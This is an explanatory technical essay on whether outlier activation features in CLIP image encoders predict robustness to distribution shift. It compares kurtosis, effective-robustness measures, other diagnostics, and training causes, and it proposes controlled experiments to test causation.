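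No model has a kurtosis between 4.6 and 7.3, so any cut-off in that gap gives the same table. With a cut-off of 10, three ResNets trained on the small datasets YFCC-15M and CC-12M no longer count as having outlier features, and the nine models that remain are exactly the nine with at least 20 points. But this cut-off was chosen after seeing the results, and a fine-tuned CoCa model discussed below is an exception to the pattern.

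Even when outlier features accompany robustness, they don't guarantee accuracy. The zero-shot ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M has outlier features (kurtosis 8.0) and the supervised ResNet-50 does not (kurtosis 2.9), but the zero-shot model is less accurate on the shifted images (18% against 30%).

Outlier features are a more useful sign of robustness when the models being compared have similar ImageNet accuracy, such as the supervised ResNet-50 and OpenAI's zero-shot ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16, which has a kurtosis of 81.0, is twice as accurate as the ResNet-50 on the shifted images. So it makes sense to check ImageNet accuracy first and treat outlier features as extra information.

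### Does the absence of outlier features mean a model is fragile?

No, and the counterexamples are not marginal:

| Model | Activation kurtosis | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp, fine-tuned | 3.1 | 15 points |
| CoCa ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 4.6 | 21 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M, zero-shot | 8.0 | 7 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on OpenAI's data, zero-shot | 73.6 | 21 points |
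| ViT-B/16, supervised | 4.2 | 2 points |

The fine-tuned DataComp model has the same kurtosis as Gaussian noise but twice the effective robustness of the YFCC-15M model, which has outlier features. The fine-tuned CoCa model and OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet-50 are equally robust, although one has a kurtosis 16 times as high as the other. The supervised ViT-B/16 has a higher kurtosis than the fine-tuned DataComp model but almost no effective robustness.

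Half of the 16 models without outlier features have at least 10 points of effective robustness. That fraction depends on the mix of models studied, 12 fine-tuned and only 4 supervised, so it doesn't carry over to other collections. Still, models with a kurtosis near 3 can have almost any level of effective robustness up to about 20 points.

This limitation matters most in ordinary practice, where people often fine-tune a pretrained encoder on their own labels before using it. Among the 12 fine-tuned models, higher kurtosis even goes with lower effective robustness (rank correlation −0.64). This is probably due to architecture, since fine-tuned ResNets tend to have lower effective robustness and slightly higher kurtosis than fine-tuned vision transformers.

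### Does higher kurtosis mean more robustness?

A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities agree on the order of a set of models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. It suits kurtosis because it ignores the size of the gaps between values, and a model with a kurtosis of 80 isn't assumed to be ten times as robust as one with a kurtosis of 8.

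To calculate it for the 12 zero-shot models, one ranks them from lowest to highest on each quantity, gives tied models the average of the ranks they span, and squares the difference between each model's two ranks.

| Zero-shot model | Kurtosis | Rank | Effective robustness | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, YFCC-15M | 7.3 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 8.0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
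| ResNet-50, CC-12M | 8.2 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 10.9 | 4 | 24 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 12.1 | 5 | 27 | 10.5 | 30.25 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 19.5 | 6 | 24 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 24.3 | 7 | 27 | 10.5 | 12.25 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 25.2 | 8 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| ResNet-101, OpenAI | 32.1 | 9 | 24 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 73.6 | 10 | 21 | 4 | 36 |
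| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 74.6 | 11 | 24 | 6.5 | 20.25 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 81.0 | 12 | 31 | 12 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 114.5. For n models the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 114.5 / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.60

An adjustment for the ties makes it 0.59. So over all 12 models, higher kurtosis does tend to go with more robustness.

Nearly all of this correlation comes from the first three rows, the models trained on YFCC-15M and CC-12M, which have the three lowest values of both kurtosis and effective robustness. Over the remaining nine models, the correlation is 0.02. Several of these nine have the same rounded effective robustness, so the correlation could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.23, depending on how the unrounded values are ordered. Of the 36 pairs among the nine, the model with higher kurtosis has higher effective robustness in 14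 and lower in 15, and the other 7 pairs are tied on effective robustness.

There is no sign here that kurtosis can rank models trained on large datasets by robustness, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. The four trained on OpenAI's data have a kurtosis between 32 and 81 and average 25 points of effective robustness. The five trained on LAION or DataComp have a kurtosis between 11 and 25 and average just under 26 points.

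Encoder width also affects kurtosis, so comparing models with the same backbone is fairer. Ranking the four ViT-B/16 models by kurtosis gives nearly the same order as ranking them by robustness, with only the LAION-2B and DataComp models swapping places. But among the three ViT-B/32 models, the one with the lowest kurtosis is the most robust.

The evidence that kurtosis measured before fine-tuning predicts robustness afterwards depends on the same three models. The rank correlation between a zero-shot model's kurtosis and the effective robustness of its fine-tuned version is 0.45 over all 12 models, and −0.31 without those three.

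These results are compatible with the WiSE-FT experiments, where kurtosis and effective robustness fell together as the weights moved from a zero-shot model to its fine-tuned version. Kurtosis can track how fine-tuning changes one encoder even if it isn't comparable between two encoders that different groups trained on different data.

### Robust compared with which data?

So far, effective robustness has meant accuracy on shifted images beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that using ImageNet as the reference favours CLIP. Models generally do best on images like their training images, so a CLIP model not trained on ImageNet gets a relatively low ImageNet score. Its predicted score on the shifted images is therefore also low, and its actual score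 exceeds the prediction.

They tested this by comparing 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using each training dataset in turn as the reference and ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. They built a YFCC test set by automatically matching captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced set of the matched images. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and so looked more robust, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was the reference.

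Their solution was to use both references at once. Instead of a line, they fitted a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies x and y, with each accuracy converted to its logit:

predicted logit on the shift = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

Effective robustness is then the distance above the plane. The results for models trained on LAION images, averaged over four shifts (ImageNet-A is left out), are:

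| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only reference | Effective robustness, ImageNet and LAION as references |
|---|---|---|
| 37 models trained on ImageNet | −5.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 14 CLIP models trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| LAION models downloaded from OpenCLIP | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| WiSE-FT blends of the LAION models | 8.3 | 4.7 |

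(The ImageNet models don't start at zero because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all the models together.)

On average, the CLIP models' advantage almost disappears, though the downloaded OpenCLIP models still lead by 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The plane also fits much better than the line. For the models in the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

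Crabbé and colleagues found outlier features in zero-shot models but not in fine-tuned ones. When robustness is measured against two references, however, the zero-shot LAION models are no more robust than the fine-tuned ones. If kurtosis follows the same pattern in these models, which Shi and colleagues did not measure, it would separate two groups that are about equally robust, and outlier features would be a poor sign of robustness by this measure.

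There are good reasons not to go that far. The method requires knowing what every model was trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's models, which have the strongest outlier features but were trained on private data. Shi and colleagues also point out that sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may not be much of a shift for a model trained on the web. In that case, the correction explains where the CLIP models' accuracy comes from, but that accuracy is the same whichever reference is used. The first definition is reasonable for someone who wants to classify sketches, but the second is better for testing whether a training method improves generalisation.

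### Other signs of robustness

Checking for outlier features requires only the encoder and some unlabelled ordinary images. Other signs of robustness require different data, and some of them predict accuracy on shifted images better.

Measuring ImageNet accuracy requires labelled ordinary images. It predicts accuracy on shifted data very well across standard models, but less well among models with similar ImageNet accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 3,000 vision transformer designs on eight shifted datasets. Designs within 1.4 points of one another on ImageNet differed by 3.8 points on shifted data on average, and by nearly 12 on some shifts. The benchmark *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies changes such as snow or a cartoon style at increasing strength, found the convolutional network ConvNeXt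 less robust than DeiT3, even though ConvNeXt had higher ImageNet accuracy.

**Knowledge of the pretraining data** requires only documentation, not images. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, most of the clearly robust ones had trained on much more data than ImageNet, but not every model with more data was robust. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Oh, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) compared six public sources of image-text pairs and found that the best source varied with the shift. A label such as "trained on LAION" therefore helps to distinguish CLIP models from ImageNet models, much as outlier features do, but doesn't reliably rank the CLIP models. The two-reference method of Shi and colleagues is far more precise, but it also requires a labelled test set that matches the pretraining data.

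**Fourier sensitivity** is the most direct competitor to kurtosis, because it too can be computed from unlabelled ordinary images. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, start from the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie), and the phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. Their phase test works as follows:

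1. Pick two random ImageNet validation images and split each into amplitudes and phases.
2. Keep the amplitudes of the first image, and move the phases of its lowest 20% of frequencies towards those of the second image, producing a path of 100 images.
3. Run all 100 images through the classifier.
4. Record how far along the path the predicted class first changes, and how much of the variation in the class probabilities is rapid instead of smooth.
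5. Average over 7,000 pairs of images.

They applied this to 33 blends of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models and to 33 other ImageNet models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy under distribution shift that a straight-line fit explains. "Phase test" is the measure of rapid variation.

| Shifted set | CLIP blends: ImageNet accuracy | CLIP blends: phase test | Other models: ImageNet accuracy | Other models: phase test |
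|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

For the CLIP blends, the phase test predicts accuracy on shifted images much better than ImageNet accuracy does, except on ImageNet-V2. It is a weak predictor for the other models. CLIP blends with smoother predictions are more accurate on shifted images, but the other models are less accurate when their predictions are smoother, so a rule learned from CLIP would rank them in the wrong order. A related measure, based on the point at which the predicted class first changes as the amplitudes are altered, is more reliable and explains between 74% and 87% of the variation when all the models are pooled. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no single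 measure was best everywhere.

The high values for CLIP call for caution, because the 33 blends come from only three encoders and neighbouring blends are nearly the same model. The kurtosis results from blends like these have the same weakness. Since both groups of researchers used WiSE-FT, computing kurtosis on the same 33 blends would compare the two signs fairly.

**Confidence on shifted images** can be measured with some images from the new setting and no labels. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. According to Crabbé and colleagues, Guillory and colleagues (2021) found that the change in average confidence between ordinary and shifted images correlates with accuracy on the shifted ones. Another method measures how often two networks agree. Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Baek and colleagues, which found that agreement between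 pairs of networks on ordinary images is linearly related to their agreement on shifted images. Researchers can use this to check, without labels, whether accuracy on the two sets is also linearly related. Both methods have a major advantage over kurtosis because they use the shift the user faces. An encoder's kurtosis is the same whether the new images are sketches or overturned chairs. Kurtosis is only a last resort for someone who can't collect any images from the new setting.

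**Training-free architecture scores** use a network's behaviour at initialisation or in the first training step to predict how good its design will be once trained. Ho and colleagues tested nine of them. The best had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with accuracy under distribution shift, so it put about 67% of pairs of designs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting parameters did slightly better (0.36). The scores can't capture the effect of pretraining data, so they can't distinguish a CLIP model from a supervised model with the same architecture.

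Three recent diagnostics based on the arrangement of a network's activations use the word "robustness" in different ways. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) multiplies each weight in a layer by the activation it receives, records which products are large for each class, and measures how different the classes are from one another. For a supervised ResNet-50, this separation was 0.23 on ImageNet and 0.08 on ImageNet-R. It fell similarly for the other two networks trained on normal ImageNet labels, an InceptionV3 and a ViT-B/32. Measures of class separation that used activations without the weights gave inconsistent results, which is a reason to take the classification head into account. But three networks are too few to tell whether the separation can rank models by robustness. The method also needs labels to sort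 the images into classes.

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) looks for signs of robustness using only ordinary labelled images. It links images of the same class whose activation vectors are near neighbours, then measures how complex the resulting graphs are overall and how smooth they are locally, a property called curvature. Across training checkpoints, lower complexity and higher curvature consistently went with higher accuracy on corrupted images. These corruptions are synthetic, however, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions is a poor guide to robustness on newly collected photographs.

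*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports that geometric measures on ordinary data predict failures that conventional measures on the same data predict only weakly. But it trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested how well a new linear classifier could separate classes the networks had never seen. The design follows *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), which used CIFAR-100 for the new classes. A network could do well on this test and still fail on sketches of classes it was trained on.

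| Sign | Data needed | Evidence on how well it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier features | Unlabelled ordinary images | Absent from all 7 non-robust models; absence says little; no clear ranking among models trained on large datasets |
| ImageNet accuracy | Labelled ordinary images | Very good across standard models; R² of 0.31 to 0.52 for CLIP blends on four of five shifts |
| Pretraining data | Documentation of the training set | Distinguishes broad groups; the best source varies by shift |
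| Accuracy on ImageNet and on pretraining data | Labelled images from both | R² of 0.91 to 0.999 on four shifts in the LAION comparison of Shi and colleagues |
| Fourier phase test | Unlabelled ordinary images | R² of 0.93 to 0.97 for CLIP blends on four of five shifts; 0.26 to 0.48 for other models |
| Change in confidence | Unlabelled ordinary and shifted images | Correlates with shifted accuracy |
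| Training-free scores | Little or none | Kendall correlation of at most 0.34, below parameter count |
| Class separation of weighted activations | Labelled ordinary and shifted images | Falls under shift in three ImageNet networks |
| Graph complexity and curvature | Labelled ordinary images | Consistent across checkpoints, on corrupted images |

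## Do outlier features cause robustness, or do both come from the training data?

Zero-shot CLIP models have outlier features and are robust, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The large activations might help a model handle unfamiliar images, or something about how these models learn might produce both. In the second case, removing the outlier features would leave robustness unchanged. Crabbé and colleagues think both come from the training data.

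Crabbé and colleagues infer that training data which is large and diverse compared with the evaluation data produces both outlier features and robustness. They give two reasons. In their comparison, outlier features occurred only in zero-shot models trained on datasets larger and more varied than ImageNet. Sun and colleagues had also found massive activations in transformers trained on large, varied datasets and none in transformers trained on ImageNet.

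Neither reason is very strong. YFCC-15M and CC-12M are only about ten times the size of ImageNet, yet CLIP models trained on them have weak outlier features. Related kinds of outlier also form in models trained only on ImageNet. The ViT-L masked autoencoder has one coordinate that is large at every token, and the supervised transformers PVTv2 and Swin v2 have high-norm tokens.

The hypothesis combines a claim about robustness with a claim about outlier features. The evidence for the claim about robustness is much better.

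### Why CLIP models are robust

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

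They ruled out training set size using earlier results. Training on a random subset of the data makes a model less accurate, but the model stays on the same trend line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

To test the effect of captions, they built ImageNet-Captions. They started from the 14.2 million image URLs in a 2011 release of ImageNet, kept the Flickr photographs in the 1,000 standard classes, and matched these to the 2012 training set. This left 463,622 images, for which they retrieved the owner's title, description and tags. The class name appears somewhere in that text for 94% of the images. They then used CLIP's method to train a ResNet-50 on the images and their text, and trained a second image encoder of the same design, with a linear head, on the same images and their class labels.

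The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same trend lines, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues also replaced the untrained text encoder with OpenAI's, already trained on 400 million captions. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They ran the opposite test on YFCC-15M, whose images do make CLIP models robust. They started with a vision transformer trained on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. Then they searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and labelled each image whose text matched exactly one class. They fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images labelled this way, out of 14.8 million, and called the result NoCLIP.

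| Model trained on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| NoCLIP ViT-B/16 | 35.7% | 18.8% |

On the trend line for ordinary models, a fall in ImageNet accuracy from 37.9% to 35.7% corresponds to a drop in accuracy of about 0.8 points on shifted data. The actual drop was 1.1 points, so the two models have almost the same effective robustness, even though NoCLIP used no language model.

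The test of prompts covered more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms, including templates made of random words. Some combinations did raise effective robustness, but only by making the classifier worse. For example, if an ordinary model has 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 30% on the shifts, replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to about 35% and 15%. The line predicts 12% on the shifts for a model with 35% on ImageNet, so the damaged model appears to have gained 3 points of effective robustness. Fang and colleagues found that mixing with a random classifier reproduced the gains from prompts.

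Finally, they looked at three methods that learn from ImageNet images without labels, including SimCLR's successor. These models had little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against contrastive learning as the cause of robustness.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training set. On this account, language helps only indirectly, by making it practical to train on a very varied set of images. Image-text pairs are easy to collect from the web because nobody has to sort the images into classes.

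One weakness of the caption experiments is that the models were poor classifiers. The best one trained on ImageNet-Captions with its original text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiments would have missed any effects of language that appear only in much better models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports the finding but describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Fang and colleagues also didn't measure diversity directly, but changed the source of the images and saw robustness change. Part of what looks like diversity may be that web collections already contain sketches and paintings, which would fit the two-reference results of Shi and colleagues.

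### Does more data give more robustness and larger outliers?

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues extended this work to six sources of image-text pairs, each with at least five million images. They trained ResNet-50 CLIP models on each source and compared the trend lines. Models trained on stock photos from Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on RedCaps, a collection from Reddit, were the most robust on ObjectNet. For ImageNet-R, the best sources were Shutterstock, LAION and CC-12M.

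Mixing data from two sources diluted the robustness that the better source provided instead of combining these strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had a trend line between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as the smaller mixture. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

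The shared-cause hypothesis attributes both robustness and outlier features to training data that is large and diverse. Size alone doesn't produce robustness, and the kurtosis values of the CLIP models suggest that it doesn't determine outlier features either. OpenAI's dataset and LAION-400M each have about 400 million image-text pairs, yet the ViT-B/16 trained on OpenAI's data has more than seven times the kurtosis of the one trained on LAION-400M. Training on LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, raised the kurtosis of the ViT-B/16 but lowered that of the ViT-B/32.

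Either OpenAI's data or its training procedure could explain its models' high kurtosis. Measuring kurtosis in models trained on the mixtures would be a good way to find out which. If the kind of data determines both kurtosis and robustness, kurtosis should move smoothly between the two sources' values as the proportions change, just as robustness does.

NoCLIP is a more direct problem for the hypothesis. It learned from the same images as the CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, but those models have outlier features and NoCLIP has none. The comparison isn't clean, because the architectures differ and NoCLIP went through a round of training on labels, which also removes outlier features from CLIP models. Still, the images alone evidently don't determine whether a model has outlier features.

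### Training choices that create or remove outlier features

Research on language models points to causes other than data. Some early papers attributed outlier features to the learned weights in the normalisation layers. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers persist without those weights and suspected the optimiser Adam. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) attributed them to attention heads, which must put their attention weight somewhere even when they have nothing useful to add. When they gave each head a gate that can switch its output off, the models developed fewer outlier features.

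He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, compared these explanations by training language models on the same text. They used a different kurtosis from the one in the CLIP comparison. For each coordinate, they first compute its typical size over all inputs (the root mean square), and then calculate how unevenly these sizes are distributed:

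kurtosis = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)²

Here sⱼ is the typical size of coordinate j. The minimum is 1, when all coordinates are equally large. In a vector of 512 coordinates, a coordinate that is always 20 gives a value of about 100 with either definition. But if the large value falls on a different coordinate for each input, and each coordinate is large equally often, every sⱼ is the same and the result is 1. The measure therefore detects consistently large coordinates but not sparse codes.

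The following models have 125 million parameters and learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles. All rows use the same high learning rate.

| Architecture | Optimiser | Kurtosis, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| Standard pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| Gated attention (Bondarenko and colleagues) | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 |
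| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 |
| Outlier Protected block | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Outlier Protected block | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

SOAP works like Adam but first rotates the weights to axes that suit the gradients, so it doesn't favour the original coordinates. He and colleagues' Outlier Protected block leaves out the usual normalisation before each step. To keep training stable, it scales down what each step adds to the token's vector and normalises only the queries and keys. A model with almost no outlier features (1.2) predicts text better than the standard model, which has many (61.4), so outlier features aren't necessary for good performance on ordinary text.

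He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from Adam and normalisation together, rather than from either alone. They also found that models trained with a smaller learning rate had smaller outliers and, in several experiments, learned just as fast.

They also found a connection with how alike a layer's vectors are for different inputs. If the activations are rescaled so that their average square is 1, then for n inputs and d coordinates

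n² × d × kurtosis + C = S

where S is the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of input vectors (including each vector with itself) and C is a similar sum over pairs of different coordinates. When a layer gives nearly the same vector to every input, S is large, so either the kurtosis or C has to be large too. In a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer whose kurtosis peaked above 1,000 was also the layer where the average similarity between inputs peaked above 0.8.

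With Adam, the similarity between inputs appears as high kurtosis. With SOAP, the inputs were even more alike, but kurtosis was low and C was large. This suggests that SOAP keeps the large shared component in the vectors but spreads it over many coordinates, much as a rotation would. The Outlier Protected block reduced both kurtosis and similarity, so it is better evidence that a network can do without the large component.

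These results may not apply directly to CLIP. In the language models, the vectors entering the final prediction layer had similar kurtosis with and without the Outlier Protected block, and He and colleagues suggest that the outliers there come partly from the task itself. Crabbé and colleagues measured the corresponding layer in CLIP, so the data may have more influence on it than on the layers where the architecture made such a difference.

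Image models also differ in that outliers can appear and disappear within a single training run on ImageNet, so measuring only the finished model can miss them. When He et al. trained a ViT-B on ImageNet labels, its kurtosis (averaged over layers) rose to about 20 and then fell sharply. Kurtosis in a version with the Outlier Protected block peaked at 4.5, but by the end of training the standard model's was lower. Final accuracy was 78.7% for the standard model and 79.5% for the Outlier Protected version.

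The supervised ResNets and NoCLIP have no outlier features, so neither AdamW nor the images in YFCC-15M are enough to produce them. Most plausibly, the data and the training method both matter. Training on captioned images may lead a network to build a large shared component, and the architecture and optimiser then affect how large it becomes and whether it falls on single coordinates.

### The pruning experiment

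In 2023, Crabbé and colleagues presented an experiment as evidence that the privileged directions explain the robustness of zero-shot models. They set the singular values of the classification head to zero one by one, starting with the smallest, so that the corresponding directions no longer affected any class score. They could remove about 80% of the directions before accuracy or effective robustness changed noticeably.

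A zero-shot model's robustness therefore depends on the remaining 20% of directions. For a ViT-B/32 with 512 output coordinates, that is still about 100 directions, and perhaps one of them is privileged. The experiment didn't remove that direction or the outlier features, so it doesn't show how robust the model would be without them.

When Crabbé and colleagues repeated the experiment on fine-tuned and supervised models, these also tolerated the loss of the least important 80% of directions. The supervised models have no outlier features and almost no robustness. All these classifiers can therefore do without most directions, as the researchers acknowledge in the final version of the paper.

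Crabbé and colleagues did see a difference in the last 20%, where the ImageNet accuracy of supervised models fell faster. The supervised ResNet-50 started out more accurate than the zero-shot one but dropped below it there. They take this as a sign that the zero-shot model's most important directions are better at telling the classes apart. That may be true of these directions as a group, but the privileged direction may have contributed little. A better test would remove only the most privileged direction, or replace each image's component along it with the average, and then measure accuracy on the five shifts.

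### What a constant coordinate can do

Some simple algebra shows what to expect if an outlier feature has the same value for every image. Suppose coordinate 1 always equals k. The score for class c is then

s(c) = k × w(c, 1) + the sum over the other coordinates i of w(c, i) × h(i)

where w(c, i) is the weight that the head gives coordinate i for class c. The term k × w(c, 1) depends on the class but not on the image. One could delete the coordinate, add this fixed number to the class score instead, and get exactly the same scores. The new model has no outlier feature but makes the same predictions, on shifted images too as long as the coordinate stays constant there.

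Suppose k is 20 and the weights are 0.10 for "lion" and 0.05 for "tiger". The coordinate then adds 2 to the lion score and 1 to the tiger score.

| | Lion score without the coordinate | Tiger score without it | Lion score with it | Tiger score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Photograph B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The model labels A a lion and B a tiger with the coordinate, but labels both tigers without it. All the information that distinguishes the photographs is in the other coordinates, but the head relies on the fixed advantage of 1 that this coordinate gives "lion". This is why setting a constant activation to zero can ruin a model, while setting it to its average changes nothing. A large drop in accuracy after zeroing therefore doesn't prove that a coordinate carries information about images.

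CLIP divides every vector by its length before comparing images with captions. An outlier of 20 among 511 ordinary coordinates increases the image vector's length from about 22.6 to 30.2, which shrinks the differences between class scores by a quarter but doesn't change the order of the scores. Caption vectors differ in length, though, so a coordinate that has the same value in every caption ends up larger in short vectors than in long ones after the division, and this can favour some classes.

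### Evidence that the large coordinates are not constant

In the concept tests, the component along the strongest direction varied with the image, so it isn't purely constant, but its large size may still not matter. If the component averages 20 over all images and typically deviates from that average by about 1, the kurtosis will be almost the same as for a constant 20, yet the deviations may rank the images accurately by texture. The texture results are therefore consistent with either a large activation that helps with recognition or a useful direction of normal size with a large constant added.

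Schrodi and colleagues studied the coordinates that separate CLIP's image vectors from its text vectors. They set coordinates to zero one at a time, starting with those whose averages differ most between images and captions, and rescaled the vectors to length 1 after each step. Performance fell sharply at first, then partly recovered as they removed more coordinates and the two groups of vectors moved closer together. This happened both when matching images to captions and on ImageNet.

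They explain the pattern with a small example in which the vector is (8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3) for an image, (5, 0.13, 0.035, 0.02) for the correct caption and (5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.45) for a wrong caption.

| Coordinates set to zero | Similarity to the correct caption | Similarity to the wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| The first | 0.822 | 0.917 |
| The first two | 0.993 | 0.986 |

The first coordinate is 5 in both captions, so before rescaling it doesn't distinguish them. But the correct caption is almost entirely made up of that coordinate, while the wrong one has larger values elsewhere, so it points further from the image's direction. Removing the first coordinate reverses the captions' ranking, and removing the next one restores it. The initial drop in CLIP's performance may likewise come partly from zeroing and rescaling rather than from a loss of information about the image.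 Schrodi and colleagues didn't test shifted images, so their experiment doesn't show whether outlier features are linked to robustness.

Schrodi and colleagues also propose that these coordinates arise because captions leave out much of what is in the images, not because the images are diverse. A caption usually mentions one or two objects from a picture that contains far more, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption will include. Training then can't make matching pairs very similar, so the loss can fall further only if non-matching pairs become less similar, which pushes images and texts apart. They conjecture that the network uses a few coordinates for this because doing so reduces the similarity of matching pairs only a little.

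To test the explanation, they trained CLIP models on CC-12M with full, half and quarter captions. The gap between images and texts was smaller when the captions were more complete. On a synthetic dataset of digits, training with captions that described every attribute of the image closed an initially large gap.

If that also explains the outlier features, they would reflect how little information captions contain, whereas robustness comes from varied images. Web data has both properties, so outlier features and robustness would still occur together. The ImageNet-Captions models count against this idea, because their training texts, such as "Reflected Duck", leave out most of the picture, yet the models' kurtosis is about 3. These models may have learned from too few images to develop large coordinates, but this is only a guess.

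The same paper compared 98 models that learned from image-text pairs. Models with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better, although model size and embedding size were more strongly related to performance. When Schrodi and colleagues compared only models trained on the same dataset, those with a smaller gap tended to perform better in most cases, though few of these correlations were statistically significant. The relation between kurtosis and robustness across a collection of models could be equally misleading.

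### Twin models trained on the same data

To settle the question, one would train two models on the same data, one with outlier features and one without, and compare their robustness. Fine-tuning doesn't provide such a pair, because it changes the training data and removes the outlier features at the same time. Rotating a trained model's output does give a twin with a kurtosis of 3 and identical predictions, but the large component is still there in another direction. The experiment has to prevent the component from forming. One version would be:

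1. Choose image-text pairs that are known to make CLIP models robust. Fifteen million pairs from LAION would do, since Nguyen and colleagues saw clear differences between sources at that scale.
2. Train a CLIP vision transformer in the usual way and check that the activation kurtosis of its last layer is well above 3.
3. Train a twin on the same pairs with a change that prevents large activations, such as the Outlier Protected block or a direct penalty on kurtosis. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Nrusimha and colleagues that uses such a penalty in language models.
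4. Check that the component has gone, using a measure that rotation doesn't affect, such as the average similarity between the vectors of different images.
5. Measure both models on ImageNet and the five shifts at several stages of training, and repeat the whole procedure with different random starting weights.

The fifth step is necessary because the change may also affect ordinary accuracy. With several measurements per model, one can compare trend lines instead of single points. If both twins lie on the same line, the outlier features were a by-product. If the twin without them lies on a lower line, either the large activations contributed to robustness or the change did some other damage. Repeating the experiment with a different way of preventing outlier features would help distinguish these two cases.

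Another useful experiment would be to produce outlier features in a model that isn't robust, for example by training on ImageNet-Captions with a higher learning rate. If the model's kurtosis rose but its robustness did not, outlier features would not be sufficient for robustness. They don't seem to be necessary either, because the fine-tuned CoCa ViT-L/14 is robust without them.

Two existing pairs of models come close. He and colleagues' ViT-B models differ in architecture and have similar ImageNet accuracy, but they report no accuracy on shifted images, and models trained on ImageNet labels have hardly any effective robustness to lose. He and colleagues also mention that Wortsman and colleagues trained CLIP models with scaled-down residual branches, partly to keep activations from growing. Measuring kurtosis and accuracy on the five shifts for those models and their ordinary counterparts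 would be an easy first step.

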